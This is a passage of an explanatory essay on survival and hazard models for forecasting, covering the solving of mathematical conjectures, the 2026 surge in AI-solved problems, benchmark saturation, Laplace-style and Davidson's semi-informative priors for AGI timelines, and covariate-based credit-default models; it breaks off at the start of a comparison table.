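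The curve first falls below one half at 15 years, so that is the median wait. A constant hazard fitted to the same data gives a median of 12 years.

The standard error is roughly S(t) times the square root of the sum of dᵢ / (nᵢ(nᵢ − dᵢ)). At nine years that makes the estimate 54%, plus or minus 20 points. The estimate is less certain at the right-hand end of the curve, where one solution at 15 years cut it in half. If the last problem had been solved at 20 years, the curve would have dropped to zero, but one problem is too little evidence that none can last longer. The method also gives no estimate beyond the longest record, so a forecaster who wants one has to fit a formula.

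The estimator also implicitly assumes that the hazard depends on a problem's age and not on the calendar year, because it pools data from a problem whose tenth year was 1920 with data from one whose tenth year was 2020.

### What Wikipedia's conjectures implied

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, applied this method to real conjectures (Bergal 2020, *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*). The group collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014 and recorded when each was posed and, if resolved, when. In 2020 it recorded which ones had changed status. An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years, equivalent to a constant hazard of 0.59% a year, closely fitted the resulting Kaplan-Meier curve.

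Bergal lists several ways fame could distort the result. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, which would make the hazard look too high. Especially hard conjectures may be more notable, which would make the hazard look too low. Very recent solutions are probably also easier to remember, which matters because the rate at which mathematicians pose conjectures has changed. The last hundred years of the curve also rest on few cases.

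The fitting method makes that last issue worse. The group fitted a line to the logarithm of the survival curve, which gives a point based on two or three problems as much weight as one based on many. The group left out the final point, at 750 years, because survival there was zero and zero has no logarithm. Bergal thought the point looked consistent with the fitted curve anyway.

An earlier study of Wikipedia's list reached a similar rate with more reservations. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, found usable dates for 144 conjectures, 60 solved and 84 open. They simulated catalogs of conjectures, with the number posed growing by 2% a year, to find which waiting-time distribution best fit the real data. A constant hazard of 1% a year fit well, but so did three other distributions, including a lognormal. For a conjecture that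 has already been open for 300 years, their lognormal gives a hazard of about half the constant rate.

Hisano and Sornette were also responding to a 2010 forecast in *New Scientist*, which gave a 50% chance that someone would settle P versus NP, the central open question of computer science, by 2024. No one has settled it yet. The forecast used the waiting times of 18 solved problems, and leaving out open problems biases such an estimate towards short waits. Hisano and Sornette's own figure was 41%, which also seems too high, because it is what a 1% annual hazard gives over all 53 years from 1971, when the problem was posed, to 2024. By 2012 the problem had already been open for 41 of those years, and the same hazard gives only 11% for the remaining 12.

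They concluded that there was too little data, and that mathematics was too non-stationary, for a meaningful answer. The number of mathematicians had grown for centuries, and their tools had improved.

Other lists give somewhat different rates. The table's rates for the Green, Smale and Millennium lists are METR's counts of solved problems divided by approximate problem-years, through the end of 2025.

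| List | Solved | Approximate yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia conjectures, AI Impacts | | 0.6% |
| Wikipedia conjectures, Hisano and Sornette | 60 of 144 | 1% |
| Green's open problems, from 2019 | 13 of 101 | 2% |
| Smale's problems, from 1998 | 4 of 18 | 0.9% |
| Millennium Prize Problems, from 2000 | 1 of 7 | 0.6% |

A forecaster choosing among these in December 2025 would have faced a threefold range, which is modest for a reference class. They could reasonably have thought that the main uncertainty was which list to use.

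### The break in 2026

At a solution rate of 0.59% a year, a list of 100 open problems should produce about 0.3 solutions in six months. In early December 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 solutions over the previous six months among the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics. That was more than the total from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a full year was four. On November 20, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models solved the Riemann hypothesis.

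The ratio of 32 to 0.3 does not reliably measure how much faster mathematics became, because the two lists contain different populations of problems. AI Impacts took conjectures that happened to appear on Wikipedia, including many that mathematicians had settled long ago, while djbinder ranked problems by how often papers mention them. Much-discussed problems may attract more effort, which would raise their hazard, or they may be famous because they are hard, which would lower it.

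This objection doesn't explain the break, which also appears within djbinder's own list. At most 31 problems were solved in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025, or 0.9 a year, and then 32 were solved in six months, which is about 70 times as fast. Solving 32 of 100 problems in half a year implies a hazard of 77% a year. Had the hazard been that high in the preceding decades, half of the remaining problems would have been solved every eleven months.

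The ratio could still be too high if papers stop mentioning problems once they are solved. Problems solved in the 1990s may then have slipped down the ranking, making the count for earlier years too low. But the missing cases would have to outnumber the recorded ones many times over to account for a seventyfold change.

Under a constant rate of 0.9 a year, the chance of 32 or more solutions in six months is negligible. The exact probability is unreliable because the solutions were not independent, as a handful of AI models contributed to many of them. But this dependence gives little reason to doubt that the hazard changed, since the arrival of those models is what changed it.

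The new hazard also extends beyond disproofs, which might be easier for a machine that can search quickly for counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

The fields also did not all speed up together. In August 2026 METR found a sharp acceleration in the discovery of software vulnerabilities. The encryption library OpenSSL, for example, had 39 vulnerabilities reported by early August, compared with 6 in all of 2025. But seven series on the efficiency of algorithms, from chess engines to data compression, showed no clear change. A forecaster who pooled all these fields into one reference class would have missed the acceleration in some and wrongly inferred one in others.

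### A rate per year and a rate per attempt

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released papers that solve or advance 372 of about 4,000 problems it had posed to an unreleased model. That 9.3% is a rate per attempt, so it isn't directly comparable to the 0.59% per year from AI Impacts.

The event also needs to be defined as carefully as before. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI described 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Counting only full solutions gives about 234, or 5.9% of the problems posed. OpenAI soon withdrew three papers, which hardly changes the figure.

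As with researcher-years, the yearly hazard is the chance per attempt times the number of attempts per year, and the historical record doesn't separate the two. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, a collection of unsolved problems for testing AI, asks contributors how many mathematicians have seriously tried each problem, and the answers range from 2–4 to 50–100. A problem that has been open for fifty years may therefore have had very few serious attempts.

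AI makes attempts at open problems cheap. OpenAI said that almost all of its results came from one agent given one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the average computing cost of a result at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost about the same, posing all 4,000 problems cost between $400,000 and $4 million. A laboratory can make that many attempts whenever it likes, so the dates of the solutions mainly reflect when it chose to run the model and publish.

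Multiplying is risky, though, because repeated attempts on the same problem are not independent. If they were, twelve attempts with a 5.9% chance of success each would solve 52% of the problems. Suppose instead that the model has a 60% chance per attempt of solving 390 of the 4,000 problems and no chance of solving the rest. The first pass again solves 234. The second solves 94 of the 3,766 left, or 2.5%, and the third solves 37, or 1.0%. Twelve passes would solve fewer than 10% of the 4,000. This is frailty with time measured in attempts. Forecasters cannot distinguish it from the independent case after only one pass, because the first pass solves 234 problems either way.

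The success rate is also specific to the problems, model and budget used. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a rate of 45%. Neither rate applies to a new problem unless that problem resembles the ones OpenAI posed.

### When a change-point test would have noticed

A change-point test checks whether one constant rate explains a series of events better than two rates with a break between them. One version, the cumulative sum (CUSUM), keeps a running score as events arrive. Let λ₀ be the old rate and r the ratio of new rate to old that the forecaster wants to detect. Each event adds ln r to the score, each unit of time subtracts (r − 1)λ₀, and the score resets to zero whenever it would go negative. The score is the logarithm of how much more probable the data since the last reset are under the new rate than under the old one.

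The old rate in djbinder's list is 0.9 solutions a year. A running score can detect a tenfold jump from that rate. Each solution adds 2.30 to the score, and each month without one subtracts 0.68. The alarm sounds at 4.6, when the data are 100 times more probable under the new rate than under the old one. The third solution sets it off if it comes within 3.4 months of the first. A false alarm would occur every few decades, and the earlier record year, with four solutions, might have caused one.

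The results that drew attention in 2026 came quickly enough to trigger the alarm. Fortune (2026) reports that an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old geometry conjecture of Paul Erdős in May, and that Anthropic's Claude was used to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge dates the refutations of the Dinitz-Garg-Goemans and Maxwell conjectures to July 23 and July 30, respectively. OpenAI announced ten more results on August 1. If a list with the same base rate had contained the first three of these problems, the alarm would have sounded on July 23, and the estimated break would have been in May.

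That result depends on having the right list in advance. Anyone who assembles a list after reading the news will find a break in it. Green's list, which nobody chose for this purpose, still showed no clear break in mid-August. Its old rate of 1.9 solutions a year implies 1.15 by August 14, and there had been three, even counting the half-solved Problem 100 as one. A constant rate would produce three or more about 11% of the time. METR, which was looking for a break around January 2026, reasonably called the evidence from such lists weak.

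A bigger database doesn't necessarily help. *Erdős problems in the AI era* (Willems) tracks a public database of more than a thousand problems posed by Erdős. The database's editors marked existing problems as resolved 171 times between October 2025 and September 2026, about 27% of the open ones in a year. But the monthly counts ranged from 3 to 28, with a variance about six times what a Poisson process would produce, so a simple change-point test would repeatedly give false alarms. The total was also lower in the second six months (75) than in the first (96), although the most famous results came in the second. The dates show when editors updated the database, which can be long after a problem was solved. Nothing from the October 6 release had appeared in it by October 17.

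Sometimes a jump comes with no earlier sign to detect. The matrix-multiplication exponent measures how fast the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers must grow with their size. METR saw no acceleration in it in August. Six improvements since 2010 had lowered the best proven bound by only 0.0024, to 2.3713. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) catalogs OpenAI's October collection, which includes a bound of 9/4, or 2.25. That result lowers the bound by about fifty times as much as the previous fourteen years of work did.

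A change-point test can help a forecaster abandon an obsolete rate sooner, but it can't detect a change before it happens. To allow for a change in advance, the forecaster has to assign it a probability. Suppose that in mid-2026 a forecaster had assigned a 10% chance to the hazard of 0.59% becoming a hundred times higher for the next six months. The expected number of solutions among 100 problems would have risen from 0.3 to 2.8, with about nine tenths of the 2.8 coming from the higher-hazard case. Choosing the probability is the hard part, and covariates such as AI capability are one possible basis for it.

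Extrapolating the rate of 77% a year from after the break would again assume stationarity, and frailty suggests that the problems still open are harder. Willison (2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that good open problems are "being mined in a non-renewable fashion". Tao also worries that researchers will stop sharing promising directions, since even a rumor that someone is working on a problem can attract a massive AI effort to solve it first. Future lists of open problems would then omit many of the most promising ones.

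### Benchmarks as a second reference class

AI benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, resemble AI milestones more closely than conjectures do, and their lifetimes are much shorter. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examines 60 text-based benchmarks between 1 and 114 months old. The sample includes only benchmarks with usable public leaderboards, most of them drawn from major developers' reports and widely cited papers.

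They call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models and those models are near the highest level observed. Their saturation index is e^(−R²), where R is the gap between the first and fifth scores divided by the statistical error of that gap. The index approaches 1 as the top models become indistinguishable. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which counts as high or very high saturation.

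Of the benchmarks released in the past 24 months, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those older than 60 months. This trend was not statistically significant by itself. In a regression that included other properties, age and test set size had the most consistent associations with saturation, and larger test sets were associated with less saturation. Keeping the test questions private made no detectable difference, but only four of the benchmarks had private questions.

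The finding about size is partly built into the index. Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 86%. The same scores give an index of 0.79 on a benchmark with 1,000 questions, which counts as high saturation, and 0.47 on one with 10,000, which does not. The error formula uses the square root of the number of questions to soften this effect. When size was removed from the formula, only 23% of benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation bands, although their ranking changed much less.

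The larger difficulty for a time-to-event model is that Akhtar and colleagues observed each benchmark only once. The Kaplan-Meier steps above need solution dates, but the snapshot shows only that a benchmark was already saturated, not when that happened, so those steps do not apply. As a rough calculation, if benchmarks in the youngest group are typically one year old, the 42.9% that were saturated imply a hazard of about 0.56 per year. At that rate, only 2% of benchmarks would remain unsaturated at 80 months, but 45.5% of those older than 60 months were still unsaturated.

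The hazard may fall because some benchmarks are much harder to saturate than others. Newer benchmarks may also be saturating faster because AI is improving faster, or developers may have stopped reporting old benchmarks once they were saturated, which would have kept those out of the sample. Saturation can also reverse if a new kind of model pulls ahead of the rest, so it is not always a one-time event. Dated leaderboard histories, which Akhtar and colleagues recommend for future work, would let a forecaster tell these explanations apart.

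## Estimating the chance of a milestone that has never happened

A forecaster can count events in a list of solved problems, but the record for a milestone such as AGI contains one case and no events. The constant-hazard estimate, which is the number of events divided by the time observed, is therefore zero whether researchers have been trying for one year or seventy. To get a positive estimate, a forecaster has to add assumptions or other data, and the result depends heavily on which ones they add.

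### Laplace's rule and the length of a trial

Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. His rule of succession assumes that each day is a trial with the same unknown probability of success, and that every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely before the first trial. After S successes in n trials, the chance that the next trial succeeds is (S + 1) / (n + 2), which is equivalent to adding one success and one failure to the observed record and taking the fraction of successes.

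AI research became a field at a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. Counting from then to the end of 2026 gives 70 yearly trials without AGI, so the chance of AGI in 2027 is 1/72, or 1.4%. If 2027 passes without it, the chance for 2028 is 1/73, and so on. The chance that all ten years to the end of 2036 pass without AGI is 71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 71/81, or 87.7%. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is therefore 12.3%.

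The weakness of Laplace's rule is that its forecast depends on the chosen length of a trial. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine a region that has gone ten years without an earthquake. Treating that decade as one trial gives a 2/3 chance that the next decade will also have no earthquake, while treating it as ten one-year trials gives 11/21, or about 52%.

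They disagree because Laplace's rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success however long it lasts. Before seeing any data, the first seismologist gave an empty decade a 1/2 chance, and the second gave it a 1/11 chance. The rule gives absurd results for AGI. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Davidson points out that yearly trials imply a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. Monthly trials raise the ten-year figure to 99%.

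After seventy years without the milestone, the choice of trial length matters much less. For the ten years to the end of 2036, the rule gives a probability of 11.1% with decades as trials, 12.3% with years and 12.5% with months.

### A version that does not depend on the unit

Those three figures approach a limit, and Sevilla and Erdil recommend using it. Divide T empty years into N equal pieces. The next t years then contain Nt/T pieces of the same length, and by the same cancellation as before, the chance that they are all empty is (N + 1) / (N + Nt/T + 1). As N grows, the two 1s stop mattering and the expression becomes

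1 / (1 + t/T).

For the earthquakes this gives 1/2. For AGI it gives 1 / (1 + 10/70), or 87.5%, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 12.5%.

Sevilla and Erdil derive the same formula another way, by giving a wait of k steps a weight proportional to 1/k². If S events have happened in a window of T years that the forecaster fixed in advance, the chance of no further events in the next t years is (1 + t/T)^(−(S + 1)).

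If no events have occurred in T years, the survival function for a further t years is T / (T + t), and the hazard is 1 / (T + t). Today's hazard is 1 / T, or 1.4% a year, and it falls to 1.25% by 2036. The median further wait always equals the wait so far, which puts the median for AGI in 2096, but the mean wait is infinite. The hazard falls because the forecaster is unsure of the true rate, as it does in a group whose members have different rates.

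The formula uses only elapsed time, so it gives the same answer for any goal that people have pursued since 1956. Davidson, in *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a shorter account of the same work, notes that Laplace's rule would treat a ladder to the moon exactly like AGI. The rule would also suggest that a building that has stood for a month will probably last about another month, because it ignores what we know about how long buildings last. Sevilla and Erdil likewise warn that their own version works badly when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the record is still short.

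### Davidson's semi-informative prior

Davidson adds the missing knowledge by generalizing Laplace's rule. AGI here means software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than the human would cost. The forecaster chooses four inputs:

- **The start date**, before which failure says little about later prospects. Davidson mostly uses 1956.
- **The trial**, which can be a calendar year or a given increase in research effort or computing power.
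- **The first-trial probability**, 1/m, which is the chance that the first trial would have succeeded. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2.
- **The number of virtual successes**, v, which controls how fast failures lower the estimate.

After n failed trials, the chance that the next one succeeds is 1 / (m + n/v). The first-trial probability, 1/m, mostly determines this chance when n is small, and the number of failures mostly determines it when n is very large.

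Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100. After 100 failures, it falls to 1/1,100 if v is 0.1, 1/200 if v is 1, and 1/110 if v is 10. Davidson finds the drop too steep when v is 0.1 and too shallow when v is 10, and mostly sets v to 1. A very large v treats the hazard as already known, so the model reduces to the exponential distribution.

With v = 1, the chance of success within the next k trials is k / (m + n + k − 1). Davidson's central first-trial probability is 1/300 a year. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, and 16 years remained to the end of 2036, so the chance of AGI by then was 16 / (300 + 64 + 16 − 1) = 16/379, or 4.2%. That matches Davidson's figure. (Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a visual guide to the report, gives the first-trial probability itself as 4%. That is a slip, since a first-trial probability of 4% would give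 15% by 2036.)

| First-trial probability | AGI within ten years of 1956 | By 2036, seen from the end of 2020 | By 2036, seen from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 91% | 19.8% | 12.3% |
| 1/50 | 16.9% | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 9.2% | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.9% |

From the end of 2026, the 1/300 prior gives a 2.6% chance of AGI in the next ten years, and the time-invariant rule gives 12.5%. The two calculations are 10/379 and 10/80, which differ only by the 299 extra years in the first denominator. A first-trial probability of 1/300 has the same effect as 299 failed years before 1956, so the time-invariant rule would give the same result if the search for AGI had already lasted 369 years instead of 70.

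Both rules treat the evidence since 1956 the same way and differ only in their assumptions about 1956 itself. Their estimates of today's hazard differ by a factor of about five, and it would take roughly 230 more years without AGI to reduce that factor to two.

The long record of failure contributes little to low forecasts of this kind. Seventy years without success lower an initial annual hazard of 1/300 only to 1/370, and one of 1/1,000 only to 1/1,070. Someone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 at 1% on these grounds must have thought from the start that AGI would probably take many centuries.

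### Where the first-trial probability comes from

Davidson sets this input with four reference classes, and calls all the resulting arguments fairly weak.

Davidson gives the most weight to the reference class of ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. Davidson lists 11 successes, with a median time to completion of 75 years. Because this list leaves out failures, Davidson's cautious reading is a 25% chance of success within the first century of effort, which corresponds to a 1/300 chance in the first year. An optimistic reading is a 50% chance within fifty years, which corresponds to a 1/50 chance in the first year.

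An upper limit on the yearly chance of AGI can be estimated from how often technology has transformed work and society. Davidson counts two such transformations in ten thousand years, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. That averages one every 5,000 years, but technology now advances much faster than it did in antiquity. If the chance of a transformation in a given year is proportional to that year's technological progress, the yearly rate for the late 1950s is between 1/130 and 1/40. AGI is only one possible transformation, so its chance should be lower, and Davidson uses 1/130 as the limit.

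A third argument is based on the other transformative technologies that scientists are trying to build. If ten were in progress in 2020 and each had a high yearly chance of success, we should expect several per decade, which is more than actually occur. This suggests an upper limit of about 1/100 on the yearly chance. Finally, Davidson uses the AI Impacts data on mathematical conjectures, which give a hazard of 0.59% a year (about 1/170), but considers this class the least informative.

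Davidson settles on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100. Within that range, the start date matters less. Moving it from 1956 to 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable, raises the 4.2% only to 4.8%. A start in 5000 BC would give 0.2% if ancient years counted as much as modern ones. Weighting each year by its economic growth counts those seven millennia as about 220 trials and gives 2.7%.

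### Choosing the clock

A model that measures time in calendar years counts 1957, when a handful of people worked on AI, the same as 2026. If effort is growing rapidly, much of the work ever done on the problem is recent, and the next few years will add a great deal more. Counting by calendar years then gives too much weight to the early failures and too little to the attempts still to come, and both errors lower the estimated hazard.

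The time-invariant rule, which works on any clock, shows the size of the effect most clearly. With effort measured in researcher-years, the chance of no AGI is 1 / (1 + future effort / past effort). Suppose the number of AI researchers grows by 11% a year, Davidson's preferred estimate in 2021, based on published papers. After a long period of such growth, total effort also grows by about 11% a year, so it reaches 2.84 times its present level in ten years. The chance of AGI in that time is 1 − 1/2.84, or 65%, compared with 12.5% on the calendar clock. The hazard stays at about 10% a year.

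Davidson rejects a clock that counts researcher-years because, after a thousand years of growing effort without AGI, it would still give the next year the same chance as ever. It also assumes that the millionth researcher-year is as likely to succeed as the tenth, although ideas in most fields get harder to find.

Davidson's alternative, derived from a standard economic model of research, is to count each 1% increase in total researcher-years as one trial. Suppose the level of AI technology, A, improves at a rate proportional to the number of researchers multiplied by A^φ, where φ is below 1. Then A grows as a power of total researcher-years, so each 1% increase in researcher-years raises A by a fixed percentage. If equal percentage improvements in A are equally likely to produce AGI, so are equal percentage increases in researcher-years. The evidence for φ below 1 is that during the twentieth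 century the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology improved at a roughly steady rate.

On this clock, a constant growth rate produces the same number of trials each year. Davidson sets the scale so that a field growing by 4.3% a year, the average for US research from 1930 to 2014, gets the same forecast as on the calendar clock. At AI's 11% growth rate, each calendar year then counts as about 2.5 years. For a forecast made in 2020 with the 1/300 prior, this raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%. A forecast made at the end of 2026 with the same assumptions gives about 5%.

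Faster growth increases the number of past failures as well as future attempts, so it changes the estimate less than the added attempts alone would. Under the time-invariant rule, the two effects cancel completely and the estimate stays at 12.5%.

The third clock counts percentage increases in the computing power used for the largest training run. To compare computing power with researchers, Davidson uses an OpenAI analysis of an image-recognition test. Over seven years, better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 44, or about 5.5 halvings, while total researcher-years roughly doubled. Davidson therefore treats a 1% increase in researcher-years as equivalent to a 5% increase in computing power, so an increase of about 20% in computing power counts as one calendar year.

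Computing power has grown far faster than that. Its price fell by a factor of 100 billion between 1956 and 2020, and spending on the largest run rose from a notional $1 to the $4.6 million that Davidson gives for GPT-3. Davidson assumed that the price would fall another hundredfold between 2020 and 2036. Under that assumption, the chance of AGI by 2036 would be 7% if spending reached $100 million and about 12% if it reached $100 billion.

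| Clock | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |

These are Davidson's estimates for 2036, as seen from 2020. The central figure for computing power also includes models based on the human brain and on evolution, some of which start the count only when a training run first used as much computing power as a brain uses in about two weeks. A late start removes most of the past failures, which is one reason this row is higher. (Making the hazard itself a function of computing power is a different approach, with its own data requirements.)

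The choice of clock depends on whether progress comes from each added unit of effort or from each proportional increase in effort. The history of research supports proportional increases, and therefore Davidson's version over the one that gives 65%. But as AI systems take over part of the research, effort can grow much faster than the number of human researchers, so counting researchers becomes less meaningful.

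### Allowing for "never", and the overall 8%

All these rules assume that success will come eventually. To relax that assumption, the forecaster can place an initial probability π (the never-fraction) on AGI being impossible and update it as years pass. If S is the probability of no AGI so far given that AGI is possible, the updated never-fraction is π / (π + (1 − π)S).

With the 1/300 prior, the chance of no AGI by the end of 2020 was 299/363, or 82%, if AGI is possible. An initial 20% probability that AGI is impossible therefore rises only to 23%. Including that possibility lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.2%. With still no AGI by the end of 2026, the probability that it is impossible is 24%, and the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 2.0% instead of 2.6%.

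Under Laplace's rule with yearly trials, the same 20% never-fraction rises to 95% by the end of 2026, because the rule made it almost certain that AGI would have arrived by now. The chance for the next ten years falls from 12.3% to 0.7%. A higher first-trial probability can therefore lower the forecast, which Davidson sees as a strong reason to keep that probability below 1/20. The time-invariant rule cannot include a never-fraction. It is the limit of rules with ever-shorter trials, each starting with an even chance of success, so any initial never-fraction would rise to 100% after the first stretch without success.

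Davidson's overall forecast combines the clocks in the same way, giving each an initial weight and then reducing the weight of those that gave the highest probability of AGI by 2020. The central version starts with 30% on each clock and 10% on AGI being impossible, and gives an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. The low version gives 1% by 2036, using a first-trial probability of 1/1,000, leaving out computing power and putting 20% on AGI being impossible. The high version gives 18% by 2036, using a first-trial probability of 1/100, fast growth in effort and mostly late start dates.

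### Objections and replies

The model treats AI research as a series of identical lottery draws. In an online discussion of the method, one critic argued that the earliest attempts at any invention have essentially no chance, and that success becomes nearly inevitable once the prerequisites are in place. Ancient Greek inventors could have worked for centuries without producing an electric light bulb. Another commenter answered that Thomas Edison's search for a filament was a lottery, since thousands of materials were tried one after another. The critic replied that this search was only a short period near the end of a long history.

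Davidson agrees that the assumption is unrealistic, but argues that it barely affects the result. To test this, Davidson modeled AGI as requiring a set of independent achievements, while keeping the chance of AGI in the first century at 25%. The chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% with one achievement to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred, because early success became much less likely, which left more of the probability for later decades.

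This works only because the model leaves out how many achievements remain. If the forecaster knows that three independent ones are still missing after 64 years of attempts at each, even Laplace's generous rule gives a 0.8% chance of achieving all three by 2036, compared with 20% if only one is missing. The reply therefore succeeds only if the forecaster ignores the state of the technology, and the critic's real objection is to ignoring it.

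The first-trial probability can also be criticized as arbitrary. The calendar-year forecast varies from 1.5% to 8.9% across Davidson's preferred range for it, and Davidson says a reasonable person could go beyond the individual estimates by a factor of three or more. One commenter suggested that the Dartmouth researchers' optimism justified a higher figure. Davidson accepted this as a reason to go somewhat higher, though nowhere near 50%, and conceded that knowing AGI had not arrived might have influenced the range. If so, the forecast counts the same failures twice and is too low.

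An academic reviewer objected that reporting a single probability hides how little confidence anyone should have in it. The reviewer preferred to keep a set of probabilities and choose the action with the smallest worst-case regret. Davidson's reply shows that this can change a decision. Suppose that investing in AI safety is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far, that not investing is worth 1 either way, and that four of five equally credible models predict that AGI is far. Averaging the models gives investing an expected value of 0.6, which is less than the 1 from not investing, so it favors not investing. The reviewer's approach favors investing, because the worst regret is 1 from investing (if AGI is far) and 2 from not investing (if AGI is near).

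The most serious objection is that the method ignores evidence of progress, which Davidson does deliberately. The forecast is what someone would estimate if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and since received only yearly figures on researchers and computing power, plus the news that AGI has not arrived. People who know more are supposed to adjust it. In 2021 Davidson expected this to lower the near-term forecast, because AI systems were still far from AGI. Ruling out AGI before the end of 2025 cut the central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%.

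### The 2021 numbers after 2025 and 2026

AGI did not arrive by the end of 2025, so the method now gives roughly a 4.6% chance of AGI by 2036. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in spring 2026 gave a 20% chance by 2039, which implies about 16% by the end of 2036 if the hazard is constant over the whole period. Their definition of AGI is somewhat easier to meet, however. The AI Futures forecasters give even higher probabilities.

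The time-invariant rule's 12.5% is close to the experts' figure, but this is no evidence for the rule, because it would have given the same 12.5% if AI had made no progress since 1956.

By Bayes' rule, a forecaster who moves from 4.6% to 16% is treating the evidence of recent progress as about four times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't. Moving to 50% instead requires a factor of about 21.

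A factor of four seems easy to justify, because the surge in solved mathematical problems in 2026 and METR's estimate of faster AI progress at Anthropic are both much less surprising if AGI is near. The surge also made Davidson's figure of 1/170 for mathematical conjectures obsolete. A factor of 21 also depends on whether success in mathematics and AI research will carry over to the rest of human work within ten years.

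## Letting the hazard depend on computing power, investment and capability

Davidson's clocks count research effort or computing power instead of years, but the chance of success on each trial still depends only on how many trials have failed. A more flexible approach keeps calendar time and makes the hazard a function of measured conditions. Lenders have used this approach for decades because a borrower's risk of default changes with its finances and the economy.

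### How credit models use changing conditions

The usual formula is the proportional-hazards model:

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(b₁x₁(t) + b₂x₂(t) + …)

The x's are covariates, the b's are their coefficients, and h₀ is the hazard when every covariate is zero. Raising x₁ by one unit multiplies the hazard by e^(b₁), whatever the values of the other covariates. If b₁ is 0.69, for example, each extra unit doubles the hazard.

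Early bankruptcy models used a single set of figures for each firm, usually from the year before bankruptcy if the firm had failed. Shumway (2001) argued in *Forecasting Bankruptcy More Accurately* that this gives biased probabilities. In a 1999 draft, Shumway explained that such models leave out how long each firm had been at risk, as well as the years when a firm that later failed was still healthy.

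Shumway's alternative uses one row of data per firm per year. The outcome is 1 in the year a firm goes bankrupt and 0 in every earlier year. A firm that leaves the data through a merger is censored and has no later rows. An ordinary logistic regression on these rows gives the yearly hazard, 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + bx))), which is almost the same as the proportional-hazards formula when the hazard is small. Shumway found that about half of the accounting ratios in earlier models had no statistically significant relationship with bankruptcy, but that a firm's market size, past stock returns and stock volatility were significantly related to it. A model combining these three measures with accounting ratios made better forecasts on data not used to fit it.

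*Multi-period corporate default prediction with stochastic covariates* (Duffie, Saita and Wang, 2007) extended the approach to forecasts several years ahead. Its data covered 2,770 US industrial firms from 1980 to 2004, with 497 defaults in 392,404 firm-months, an average default rate of about 1.5% a year. Its covariates were the three-month interest rate, the past year's return on the S&P 500 stock index, the firm's own stock return, and its "distance to default", which is roughly the number of standard deviations of asset growth by which a firm's assets exceed its debts.

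Distance to default mattered most. Its coefficient was −1.129, so a one-unit drop multiplies the hazard by e^1.129, or 3.1. In January 2001 the copier company Xerox had a distance to default of 0.95, and its stock had fallen 71% in a year. The fitted formula gives Xerox a default hazard of about 4.6% a year at that time. By January 2004 Xerox's distance to default had risen to 3.7, and that change alone would divide the hazard by 22.

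To test the model, Duffie and colleagues estimated it on data up to the end of 1992 and then ranked firms in later years by predicted default risk. The riskiest fifth accounted for about 92% of defaults in the following year. On a scale where random ranking scores about zero and perfect ranking scores nearly 100%, the model scored 88% one year ahead and 70% five years ahead. Moody's credit ratings scored 65% one year ahead, over a somewhat different period. The same method could not predict which firms would merge, although the data contained 872 mergers. Having many past events therefore does not ensure a useful model if the covariates are wrong.

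Credit models also benefit from stable relationships. *Have Financial Statements Become Less Informative*, a study of bankruptcies from 1962 to 2002, found that the predictive power of a hazard model with three accounting variables declined only slightly over that period.

### Forecasting the conditions as well

A forecast for next year can use this year's covariates, but a forecast for the next ten years also needs a forecast of how the covariates will change. Duffie and colleagues fitted a separate model of these changes, in which a firm's distance to default tends to return to the firm's usual level. Xerox's distance to default was 0.95 in January 2001, far below its estimated usual level of 4.4, so they forecast that the distance would rise and the hazard would fall over the following years.

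The computing power available for AI has no usual level to return to, so a forecaster has to decide how long its growth will continue and what will happen when it slows.

Because the path is uncertain, the forecast has to average over possible paths. The quantity to average is the survival probability:

S(t) = average over paths of e^(−H(t))

Suppose a milestone has a constant hazard of 30% a year if computing power grows quickly and 2% a year if it grows slowly, and the two paths are equally likely. The table compares the correct calculation with two shortcuts.

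| Method | Chance within 1 year | Within 10 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
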